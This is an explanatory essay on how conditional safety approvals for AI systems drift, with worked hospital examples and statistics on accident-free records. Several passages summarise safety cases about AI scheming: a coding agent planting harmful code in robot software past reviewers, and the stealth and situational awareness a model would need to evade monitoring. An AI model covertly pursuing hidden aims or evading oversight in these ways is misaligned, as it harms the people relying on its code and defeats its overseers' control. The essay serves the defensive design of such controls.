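# How conditional safety approvals for AI systems become unconditional, and how to keep them open to withdrawal

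## What a conditional safety approval is, and when it has drifted

A conditional safety approval allows an AI system to be used on the basis of stated evidence, within stated limits, and subject to duties that fall due later. Organisations approve AI systems this way because testing before release covers only part of what users will later do with them. A hospital, software company or government agency decides that a system is safe enough for now, for certain people and tasks, and plans to review the decision when it knows more. Medicine has an older version of this arrangement, in which drug regulators approve some medicines on early evidence, on condition that the manufacturer completes further trials.

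Over time, people may come to treat a conditional approval as final, although nobody has produced the evidence that would justify doing so. A study runs late, a safeguard weakens, more departments start to rely on the system, and the scheduled review does not take place. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Recognising it requires knowing what the approval originally contained.

### The six parts of an approval

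An approval has a claim, evidence, a scope, conditions, an expiry date and a withdrawal rule. In an invented example, a hospital group approves an AI system to draft medication orders on three wards for 12 months. A pharmacist must check every order, and a follow-up study of errors is due in month nine.

| Part | What it fixes | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the approvers hold to be true | With a pharmacist checking every order, patients on the three wards face no more medication errors than before |
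| Evidence | The grounds for the claim on the day of approval | The supplier's test results and a short pilot on one ward |
| Scope | The model version, users, tools and uses | One named version; doctors on three wards; drafting only, with no power to send an order |
| Conditions | Duties during use | The pharmacist's check; the study in month nine |
| Expiry date | The day on which permission ends unless someone renews it | The end of month 12 |
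| Withdrawal rule | Who may stop the system, on what finding, and what takes over | The medication safety committee may suspend it "if serious concerns arise"; doctors then write the orders themselves |

Of the two conditions, the pharmacist's check is a safeguard that the claim depends on. If pharmacists stop checking every order, the claim is no longer supported, even if no one has found an error. The study supplies evidence that the group did not have when it approved the system. Its date, month nine, leaves three months to read the results before the permission ends. The withdrawal rule in the example is weak because "serious concerns" could mean almost anything.

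Writers on AI assurance use different breakdowns, but many of the parts are the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An approval must also govern what happens after it is granted. *Approved Too Late* (2026) addresses this on a small scale, in software that adjusts itself while running and relies on a language model to approve its actions. The model's verdict can become outdated before the software acts on it. The paper proposes a record of the context and action the model examined, the time, a rule for expiry or renewed checking, and a fallback procedure that takes over when the approval lapses.

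Scope needs particular care with AI. A deployment decision concerns a whole system and not just a model, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, emphasises. In the hospital, the system includes the ordering software and the pharmacist. The scope still has to specify the model version, because a hospital that buys a model as a service does not control it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes how the provider chooses the way a model is served, when to release a new one and when to retire the old one, while the organisation using it neither makes nor observes those decisions. The provider can redirect a familiar model name to a different model. An approval of "the drafting assistant" that specified no version would then cover a model that nobody at the hospital had tested.

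### Who gives approvals

Four kinds of bodies approve AI systems, and they differ in what they know, what they stand to lose, and what they can switch off.

A developer approves the release of its own model. In the process Buhl and colleagues sketch, one team writes the safety case, an internal review team evaluates it, and senior management decides. The developer has the best access to the evidence and can withdraw a hosted model from every customer at once, but it also earns money from the release.

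A government may clear a model on grounds of national security. On 30 June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted the export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 for all users, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, as conditions of the clearance, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Governments can also press developers to limit who uses a model. OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model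 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

An organisation can authorise its own use of a system that someone else built. This is well established for ordinary information systems in the United States, where NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) provides for an "authorizing official" who signs an "authorization to operate". The signed document normally contains the decision, its terms and conditions, and a termination date. For AI, the difficulty is obtaining the evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They examined the risk that the agent might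 scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its users do not share. They found that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could build into its own safety case, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available. The invented hospital must likewise judge a system whose central component it cannot inspect.

A regulator has legal authority to license products and facilities that belong to others. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. For high-risk AI, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates with a time limit and a fixed scope. Systems would be continuously verified, and one that stopped complying would automatically lose its permission to operate. The design is attractive, but it assumes that verification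 would detect the failure and that the people relying on the system could manage without it from the day the certificate lapsed.

One model may have all four approvals at once, but none can replace another. For example, the Commerce Department's clearance of Fable 5 concerned national security, so a hospital could learn nothing from it about errors in drafted medication orders.

### Drift, and how it differs from earned confidence

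An approval drifts when its practical force grows beyond what its evidence and fulfilled conditions support. Practical force means what people do because of the approval: how many rely on the system, for which tasks, how little justification they expect for continuing to use it, and how strong a reason they would demand before stopping.

Suppose that in month ten the hospital group extends the system to a fourth ward. In one version, the study finished on time, was large enough to have revealed a rise in errors, and found none, and pharmacists had checked every order. The group has reason to be more confident, and if the new ward resembles the other three, wider use is justified. In a second version, the study is delayed until next year, the pharmacists now check only a sample because the drafts have looked good, and the fourth ward joins because its doctors asked. The staff may be equally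 content with the same decision, but in the second version the group has received no evidence that could have counted against the claim, and it has lost a safeguard the claim depended on, the pharmacists' check of every order.

Confidence is earned when it comes from information that could have been unfavorable, from a source that someone actually examined. Familiarity, satisfaction and the passing of time can raise people's confidence without meeting that test. Months without a reported accident are some evidence of safety, but how much depends on whether anyone was in a position to notice one.

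Drift is a fault in the grounds for an approval, so a system can be safe even when its approval has drifted. In the second version of month ten, patients might be no worse off than in the first, but the group could not show it. Even a well-run study can mislead, so an approval that has not drifted may still cover an unsafe system.

An approval can drift without any decision by the organisation that gave it. If the provider replaces the model and the hospital carries on, the hospital is relying on an approval that doesn't cover the new version. *Auditing a Moving Target* uses "drift" for the change in the model itself, but here an approval drifts only when people keep relying on it as though the old evidence still applied. To keep track of this, *R-BED* suggests recording what each item of evidence depends on, so that a change to the system invalidates the evidence in proportion to the change.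 *R-BED* describes this mechanism as untested.

### Three reasons for acceptance

Drift ends in what organisation theory calls legitimacy, which for an AI system means general acceptance that its use is proper and needs no fresh justification. Suchman (1995) identified three forms of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy*. It is pragmatic when people accept something because it serves their interests, moral when they accept it because it seems right, and cognitive when they take it so much for granted that nobody imagines an alternative.

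Suchman wrote about organisations, but the distinction also applies to a system in use. The hospital's doctors may accept the drafting system because it saves them an hour a day, or because they think that drafting with a pharmacist's check is a responsible way to work. Both are judgements that bad news can change. If the system stops saving time, or the study finds more errors, the doctors have a reason to object. Some years later, the wards may employ doctors who have never written an order without the system. They have never judged whether to use it, so they have no judgement to revise when a bad result arrives. Drift has reached its end state when the staff no longer think of using the system as a choice. Someone would then have to reopen that question before anyone could act on the finding.

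In *Organizational Legitimacy*, a review that Suchman co-wrote, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) distinguish organisations that people deem "proper", after a recent and deliberate assessment, from those that are merely "accepted", which nobody has assessed lately. Their example is a long-standing food company that shoppers take for granted and the state inspects at intervals. Even when the company passes, they argue, its standing is less secure with the inspectors than with the shoppers, because the inspectors might still find something. For safety purposes, the approval that looks least secure because somebody keeps testing it may be the best supported.

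The same review cites the 1960s saying that no one ever lost their job by buying IBM. IBM was the accepted standard, so a manager who chose anything else had to explain the choice. The burden of proof shifts in the same way when an approval drifts. People who want to stop the system have to show that it is not safe enough, although originally the people who wanted it had to show that it was.

Formal renewals do not necessarily prevent this. Deephouse and colleagues allow that some prominent organisations may receive only pro forma scrutiny, in which case the regulator's approval is itself a form of taking for granted. They also describe a model by their co-author Leigh Tost, in which people who have formed a judgement rely on it passively until some event or shock makes them reassess it. An expiry date is meant to prompt that reassessment on schedule, without waiting for an accident.

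It is less certain how regularly acceptance moves from useful to unquestioned. The review cites a 2002 study by Greenwood and colleagues, which looked at change in highly professionalised fields. Pragmatic and moral legitimacy appeared in the fourth and fifth of six stages, and cognitive legitimacy in the last. This order fits the account of drift, but the study concerned professions, not AI systems. Taking things for granted is also not always a failing, because nobody could assess every item of food they buy, and no state has the resources to examine every organisation continually. It becomes a failing when the original approval rested on a promise to find out more and nobody has done so.

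### Four forces, and two kinds of cost

Four forces push an approval in this direction. Sunk cost is money, effort or credit that has been spent and can't be recovered, which people often treat as a reason to continue. Workflow integration happens as people gradually fit their daily work around the system and stop using older skills and procedures. Reputational commitment makes the people who gave the approval reluctant to withdraw it, since doing so can look like an admission that they judged badly. Regulatory lag is the time between a system's spread and the arrival of binding rules for it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that at the end of June 2026 the US government's role in evaluating frontier models before release was still unsettled, and AI companies were working under ad hoc regulation.

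Workflow integration changes a system's switching cost, which is the future expense and disruption of giving it up and replacing it. A decision to withdraw should take account of switching cost but not sunk cost. A small calculation shows why.

Let S be what the hospital group has already spent, V the value of another year's use, H the expected harm from that use, and W the switching cost. For this calculation, all four are in euros.

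- Keeping the system comes to V − H − S.
- Withdrawing it comes to −W − S.

S appears on both lines and cancels out. Keeping the system is better for the group only if H is less than V + W.

Suppose the group has spent €900,000 on installation and training, and the month-nine study then finds more errors than anyone expected. Using the system for another year would save €300,000 in time but cause €400,000 in expected harm, a net loss of €100,000. If the doctors still write some orders themselves, going back to the old ordering procedure would cost €50,000, so the group should withdraw the system. The €900,000 doesn't affect this decision because it is spent either way. Now suppose the old procedure has lapsed and going back would cost €200,000. Keeping the system is then €100,000 cheaper than withdrawing it, even though it makes the same errors.

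V already includes the value of anything useful that past spending left behind, such as trained staff, so treating that spending as a further reason to continue would count it twice. Switching cost can include harm to patients as well as money, because an abrupt return to a procedure that staff haven't been practising can be dangerous. A hospital might also set a level of harm at which it stops using the system regardless of the cost.

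Switching cost is therefore the harder of the two to deal with. If a board continues because of the €900,000 it has already spent, a colleague can point out the mistake, but a €200,000 exit cost remains a real reason to continue even after everyone has understood it. That reason bears only on the deployment decision, because the expected harm is €400,000 whatever the exit costs. *R-BED* separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision, and the hospital needs to do the same. If the group keeps the system because it cannot afford to stop, its records should include that reason and state that the original safety claim has failed.

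## Writing an approval that new evidence can overturn

A hospital can record that a safety claim has failed only if the claim is worded so that a result could count against it. Philosophers call a claim that new evidence can overturn defeasible, and assurance engineers call a specific reason that would undermine it a defeater. Whoever drafts the approval has to state a claim that could turn out false, specify the configuration it covers, list the defeaters with an answer to each, choose the measurements that will force a review, set an expiry date, and name the person who must act.

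### A claim with a number in it

The invented hospital claimed that patients would face no more medication errors than before. Nobody could refute that claim, because it doesn't give the earlier error rate or say how large a rise would matter, or confirm it, because no study is large enough to rule out a very small rise. The group needs a baseline and a limit. Suppose that errors reached patients in 4 of every 1,000 orders in the year before the system arrived, and that the group will tolerate up to 5. The month-nine study could then refute the claim by finding a rate above 5.

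The group should also decide in advance how it will read the result. Suppose that pharmacists from another hospital re-examine 20,000 orders. The limit of 5 per 1,000 corresponds to 100 errors, but chance alone would move the count up or down. If the group accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, it can write down the outcomes before the study starts:

- With 83 errors or fewer, the evidence supports the claim. A true rate above the limit would produce so low a count less than 5% of the time.
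- With 118 errors or more, the evidence refutes it.
- With 84 to 117 errors, the claim remains unresolved.

*R-BED* uses the same labels. It requires evaluators to fix the threshold before the test and forbids them to treat an unresolved claim as a safe one. In a worked example with invented figures, testers try 25 times to make a customer-service agent issue a refund above the permitted amount, and every attempt fails. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7%, which is above the 10% limit, so the claim is unresolved. In a retest, all 60 attempts fail. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, and the evidence supports the claim for that version of the system.

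By this standard, the hospital's claim is unresolved on the day of approval. If the pilot found 2 errors in 600 orders, the true rate could still be about 10 per 1,000, twice the limit. The record should give that uncertainty as the reason for restricting the system to three wards and keeping the pharmacist's check.

### What could defeat the claim, and who would notice

The hospital has to record the model version, the release of the ordering software and the permission to draft but not send. *R-BED* adds prompts, data sources, workflow and safeguard settings. Under its default rules, a major model change invalidates evidence that depends critically on the model, while a small patch only requires someone to confirm that the evidence still holds. If the evidence depends less on the changed component, a small patch has no effect, so a supplier could change that component a great deal through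 many patches without prompting a review. *R-BED* acknowledges this gap and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on accumulated changes.

One defeater for the hospital is that pharmacists who see mostly correct drafts may start approving them out of habit. The hospital could test for this by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many the checking pharmacists catch, with a second pharmacist intercepting any they miss. "Our pharmacists are trained professionals" is a poor answer because it gives nobody anything to measure. *R-BED* credits human oversight only when tests like this, run at a realistic workload, support it.

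A trigger needs a measurement, a threshold and a deadline, and the measurement has to be available before the harm occurs. A wrong dose can injure a patient within hours, so the pharmacist's check has to prevent that injury, because a monthly count of planted errors would come too late. The hospital uses the monthly count to judge whether the check is still reliable enough to support the approval.

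*R-BED* requires an approval to expire no later than the evidence it depends on. Whether people respect such expiry dates is a separate, empirical question. *R-BED* also requires a named authoriser, who must not be the system's business owner if the potential harm is severe or irreversible.

The person named on an approval form may not understand the safety case behind it. Barrett and colleagues designed tests to check this. A coworker plants an error in the safety case and asks the decision-maker to find it, or changes one assumption and asks which claims would no longer hold, logging the answer before revealing the result. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. The tests have not been tried out by the team, so nobody knows whether passing them predicts better decisions.

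### A coding agent with a three-month claim

The same team applied much of this to its fictional robotics company, whose coding agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. The safety case opens by claiming that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, a claim that could turn out false. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

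The team then assigns half of this risk budget to harm from malicious people, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming, which gives scheming 1 in 40,000. The team leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases and examines only scheming in depth, mainly the danger that the agent plants harmful code in the robots' software.

An obvious defeater is that the agent may become more capable in month two, after the company has shown that its oversight works. The team therefore limits its claim about oversight to a stated model version, scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent must be evaluated again, and until it passes, it may propose code but cannot merge it into the company's codebase. This part of the argument is strong because the agent loses permission to merge as soon as the old evidence stops applying,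 without anyone having to notice a problem first.

Barrett and colleagues also improved the case by removing an assumption inherited from Google DeepMind, that oversight good enough for human staff would also contain an AI. They withdrew it because no measurement could count for or against it. "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case," they write. They replaced it with a quantity, the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks catch before the code is merged. They assume an adversary that writes code as well as the best reviewer, has read the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes. Several old defeaters, such as an agent that outwits its reviewers or writes more than they can read, no longer defeat the case because the new claim does not assume that a human reviewer can beat the agent. Instead, every change must trace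 back to an approved requirement and pass several automated tools with different blind spots. Another analysis looks for attacks assembled from harmless-looking pieces. Two people review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation.

Suspending the agent doesn't remove the code it has already written for robots in customers' factories. The team would therefore trace the agent's contributions, remove them from every build, audit every shipped version that contains them, and recall any version that fails. Physical limits on the robots, which software cannot override, are meant to contain some of the faults that the audits miss. The team acknowledges the rest as residual risk. Drafters in any field could copy this approach, because withdrawing a system rarely undoes what it has already produced.

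The weak point is the evidence, which the team marks "to be gathered" throughout for the new controls. The detection target, E, has no value yet. The team admits that the figure of 1 in 10,000 was not derived either, and direct testing could never establish it. If p is the chance of harm in one three-month deployment, the chance of n clean deployments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that to fall below 5% when p is 1 in 10,000, n must be about 30,000. A company running one deployment after another would need about 7,500 years. The figure would have to come from combining the strength of separate safeguards, a step the team says it has yet to justify.

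The structure has other gaps. The branch on robot software takes up the entire 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do to the company's own finance or contract systems, where the claim specifies only "acceptable residual risk". The top claim lasts three months but counts harm over the robots' lifetime, so nobody could check it on the day it expires. The configuration also leaves out the reviewers, so a change in their behaviour would not force a new evaluation, even though the team lists as an open defeater that staff may act differently as they get used to the agent.

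Of the 18 defeaters in the team's summary table, 17 remained open or unresolved. The team responded by changing the imagined executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence. The case is therefore a useful template for an approval, but it could not yet support one.

### What outside reviewers could not find in DeepMind's case

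The original DeepMind safety case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. That would require the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model lacked the required abilities. Barrett led a six-person external review of this argument, published as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). He and his co-author Robin Bloomfield also worked on the coding-agent case, so the two papers are not independent.

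The reviewers looked for conditions under which the argument would stop being valid. They found no triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in measured capability, wider deployment or new information about threats. They also found no process for feeding near misses and odd behaviour back into the risk assessment, and no firm limits on the argument's validity. DeepMind had extended the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but had not tied this to any measurable criterion.

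These omissions matter more for AI than for a bridge. Developers work hard to improve planning and situational awareness because customers value them, so ordinary product development gradually weakens an argument that the model lacks these abilities. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

The reviewers also struggled to establish what the claim covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

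The reviewers cite two accidents as evidence that severe harm does not require stealth. In 2012, a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, so only CrowdStrike counts as a defeater, but one case is enough to damage a claim that stealth is always necessary.

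In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They had little contact with the company, which may have unpublished triggers. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they credit DeepMind for the openness that made a review possible.

The review took about four person-months, spread over three calendar months. If such a review started when the approval did, a safety case that holds for four months would have one month left when the review ended, and the coding agent's three-month claim would have none. A full-time team could work faster, but anyone who wants outside scrutiny has to allow time for it when setting the expiry date, or finish it before the approval begins.

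### Release day or the whole life of a system

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without its most important feature. British nuclear engineers formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and in industries like theirs the case is supposed to follow a system from early design to decommissioning. The paper argues that AI developers instead present a system as safe to release because they could not find problems with it at release. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but they rely above all on design decisions made to reduce the chance of harm.

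DeepMind's case fits this description, but the coding-agent case does not, because it provides for new evaluations, quarantined code and audits of products in the field. The objection also doesn't fully fit the older work it criticises. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding and for some further training, and requires a new safety case once the system exceeds those buffers. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this literature includes monitoring after release and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole lifecycle. The objection goes too far if it means that AI safety cases ignore what happens after release.

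New evidence can overturn an approval more easily when the safety case records why people expected the system to be safe, including decisions made before release. Suppose a developer has removed text about biological weapons from its training data. If the safety case relies on that decision, the discovery that the filter failed reopens the case at once. If the case relies only on tests of the finished model, the same discovery may change nothing until somebody gets a worse test result.

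However, people may neglect a safety case even where tradition expects it to be kept up for a system's whole life. Safety engineers call safety cases "shelf-ware" or "paper safety" when people file them away or write them only to confirm a decision. Buhl and colleagues also note that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, even in industries that have long used them.

### "May", "must" and permission that lapses

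How firmly an approval binds anyone to look again depends on the verb. The hospital could write its rule for a new model version in several ways:

- "The committee may review the approval."
- "The committee must review the approval within 14 days."
- "Permission to use the drafts ends when the version changes, and resumes only when the committee signs a new record."

If the committee does nothing, the system keeps running whether the wording is "may" or "must", although the committee has broken a rule only under "must". The drafts stop only if permission ends automatically. The coding-agent case uses this kind of wording, since the agent loses its power to merge code until it passes a new evaluation. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a new safety case "must be prepared" once the buffers run out, but the wording does not specify who must prepare it or whether the system stays in use meanwhile.

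DeepMind's documents use a weaker verb. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *Lessons from External Review*, if a model stays below a threshold, later models developed before the next regular round of testing "are assumed not to reach" the dangerous level either. An old result therefore carries over to a new model unless somebody tests sooner. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, allows external release only after an acceptable capability assessment, which is a firm requirement but applies at the moment of release.

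European rules cover more of a model's lifecycle. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. In one of its principles, signatories "recognise the importance of continuously assessing" how well their safeguards work. A signatory could not breach a promise to recognise something, so a drafter should not treat that sentence as a duty.

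Under the Code, a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards in a model report. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer must complete a full assessment of systemic risk before it puts the model on the market, monitor the model afterwards, and complete the assessment again before it updates the report. Without the new assessment, the developer would only be rewording its old judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

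The Code places no such duty on the hospital, because its safety chapter covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models and does not cover AI systems built on them. If the provider of the hospital's model found a new danger and revised its report, the chapter would not oblige the hospital to reopen its own approval. The hospital has to write into its approval that a revised report triggers a review, and ask the provider to notify it of any revision.

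### A one-page record for the hospital

The following record, with invented names and figures, would fit on a page.

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Approval | Dr Helen Marsh, medical director, approves the system on 1 October 2026. She does not manage the drafting project. |
| Scope | Doctors on wards 1, 2 and 3 may use the system to draft orders. It cannot send them. |
| Claim | With a pharmacist checking every order, errors reach patients in no more than 5 of every 1,000 orders. The rate was 4 in the year before. |
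| Evidence so far | The supplier's tests, and a pilot with 2 errors in 600 orders. The claim is unresolved, because the rate could still be about 10 per 1,000. |
| Configuration | Model version 4.2; ordering software release 11; one checking pharmacist per ward on every shift. |
| Defeaters and answers | Pharmacists may approve out of habit: the hospital plants 100 errors a month and counts those they catch. Staff may not report errors: the study re-examines orders and does not rely on reports. The provider may change the model without notice: the hospital runs the same 200 test orders every week and compares the drafts. |
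| Triggers for stopping | A death or serious injury linked to a drafted order; any change to the configuration; any order that skips the pharmacist's check; fewer than 95 of the 100 planted errors caught. Drafting stops the same day. |
| Trigger for review | The provider revises its model report. Dr Marsh must review the approval within 14 days. |
| Month-nine study | Outside pharmacists re-examine 20,000 orders and report by 30 June 2027. Up to 83 errors support the claim. From 84 to 117 leave it unresolved, and no ward may join. At 118 or more, drafting stops. |
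| Expiry | 30 September 2027. The software switches drafting off that night unless Dr Marsh has signed a new record. |
| Who must act | Omar Reid, chief pharmacist, must stop drafting when a trigger occurs. Ana Costa does so in his absence. Neither needs anyone's permission. |
| After a stop | Doctors write orders themselves. Pharmacists recheck every active order that the system drafted. |

The last entry addresses the same problem as the code in shipped robots, since a patient may keep taking a wrongly drafted prescription for weeks after the system is turned off. Several of the thresholds are matters of judgement. Someone could reasonably argue that pharmacists should catch 98 of 100 planted errors rather than 95. The record makes that argument possible, but it cannot make up for a badly designed study.

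By contrast, a sentence built on the hospital's original withdrawal rule would read, "The hospital will review the system regularly and may suspend it if serious concerns arise." Nobody could show that the hospital had broken this rule, because it sets no review date or error limit and names no one to raise concerns. The hospital could say that a missed review was still to come, any number of errors would be compatible with the approval, and everyone on the committee could wait for someone else to speak.

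A record with all of these can still fail to show that a claim was wrong if someone changes the record's scope after the results come in. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether a safety case is coherent only because someone has narrowed the system's boundary. If most of the errors occurred on ward 2, and the next record covers only wards 1 and 3 and reports that the claim has held, the hospital has removed the evidence against its claim. Dropping the ward may be the right decision, but the new record has to include the errors that led to it.

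## What a record without accidents does and does not prove

Suppose doctors draft 30,000 orders with the system in the hospital's first year of using it, and no death or serious injury is linked to any of them. A committee member proposes relaxing the conditions because nothing went wrong. The year without accidents is evidence of safety, and we can estimate how strong it is with a short calculation if the wards meet the calculation's assumptions.

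### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one order causes serious harm. Assume that p is the same for every order and that the orders are independent of each other. As with the coding agent's clean deployments, the chance of n harmless orders in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

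- Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
- Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3.
- The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports no complications from an operation in a series of more than 30 patients. The hospital's 30,000 orders without serious harm give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000 would take 3 million such orders, or a hundred years at the same pace.

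The rate of harm could be far lower than the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing upper bounds out of caution can backfire when they feed into a later decision. Suppose doctors had earlier written 300,000 orders by hand, also without serious harm. The bound for handwriting would be 1 in 100,000, so the AI system would look ten times as dangerous only because its record is shorter. The hospital should therefore not treat the bound as the expected rate of harm when it decides whether to keep the system.

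The bound also doesn't guarantee another year without serious harm. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude that an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate should, after a period without failures, expect a 50% chance of a failure in the next period of the same length. On that reasoning, after one year without serious harm, the hospital has a 50% chance of serious harm in the second.

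An observer with good earlier evidence may be more confident, but a short clean run adds little to that confidence. In one of their examples, engineers test a program for 1,000 hours and want to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing. They can make that claim only if they essentially believed it before the test. The hospital may rightly grow more confident with each order, but a strong claim also needs strong grounds beyond the clean record.

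### How AI deployments break the assumptions

The calculation assumes one unchanging system. If the hospital moved to a new model version after 24,000 orders, the new version has a record of only 6,000, and its bound is 1 in 2,000. Some of the older record may carry over if the versions are similar enough, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between programs that would determine how much. A run of successful updates also gives only limited assurance about the next one. If their formula for the record of a development method is applied to updates, the chance that the next update succeeds after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior opinion about the success rate. After ten good updates, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is bad.

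A new use raises a similar problem, because a program's reliability depends on what people ask of it. If the fourth ward treats children, whose doses depend on weight, 30,000 orders for adults may include almost no relevant cases. The same can be true on the original wards. Suppose the model makes a dangerous mistake only with one blood thinner in patients with kidney failure, and 60 of the year's orders were of that kind. For those patients, the clean record gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the rate of that mistake.

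The assumption of independence is harder to defend for rare, severe harms. A faulty update could produce wrong doses on every ward in a single night. For that kind of failure, the hospital's year of use amounts to perhaps a dozen trials, one per update, rather than 30,000, one per order. The rule also counts failures without regard to severity, so a bound on how often harm occurs does not limit how many people one event might injure.

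Some failures also never reach the record. If staff recognise and report only one serious injury in five, a year without reports might show that reported injuries occur in at most 1 in 10,000 orders, but actual injuries could still occur in as many as 1 in 2,000. Reporting may also get worse when safety does. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes a study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor. An organisation that sees fewer reports therefore has to find out whether people have stopped reporting.

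The pharmacists' checks can also make the model look better than it is. If they catch 95% of dangerous drafts, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on harm after the check is compatible with dangerous errors in 1 of every 500 drafts. If the hospital then checks only a quarter of the orders because the year was clean, the rate of harm could rise to about 1 in 650, even with no change in the model. The record is evidence for the safety of the model and the pharmacists together, so it cannot justify removing the pharmacists.

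### When the required failure rate is very low

Civil aviation has an extreme version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that its most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. An observer with no prior opinion would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

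Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Separate teams can write several versions of a program so that one corrects another, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The same problem may also arise when one AI model checks another. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the program, which may not match the world the program runs in. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for demonstrating such low failure rates in complex software before the software had been in use for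 a very long time.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found the basic message still valid. They acknowledged that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks the results can be trusted. A supplier could run three million invented medication orders over a weekend, but somebody would have to show that they resemble real ones and that the marking program recognises a dangerous dose. Littlewood and Strigini also denied some readers' claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

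Some engineers had used the 1993 argument to defend certification without numbers, arguing that nobody could demonstrate the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this. They argued that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, an organisation can decide not to deploy, or can openly accept a less demanding requirement as a judgement about tolerable risk.

It can also avoid relying on the software alone for safety. British nuclear guidelines, which they cite, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. This is a reason for the hospital to treat the pharmacist's check as a permanent part of the system.

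Pooling records can support a tighter bound. A hundred hospital groups of the same size would produce 3 million orders in a year. That total would support a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 only if all the groups used the same version in similar ways and reported every serious injury. Even then, patients would be exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

### An adversary that waits for the certificate

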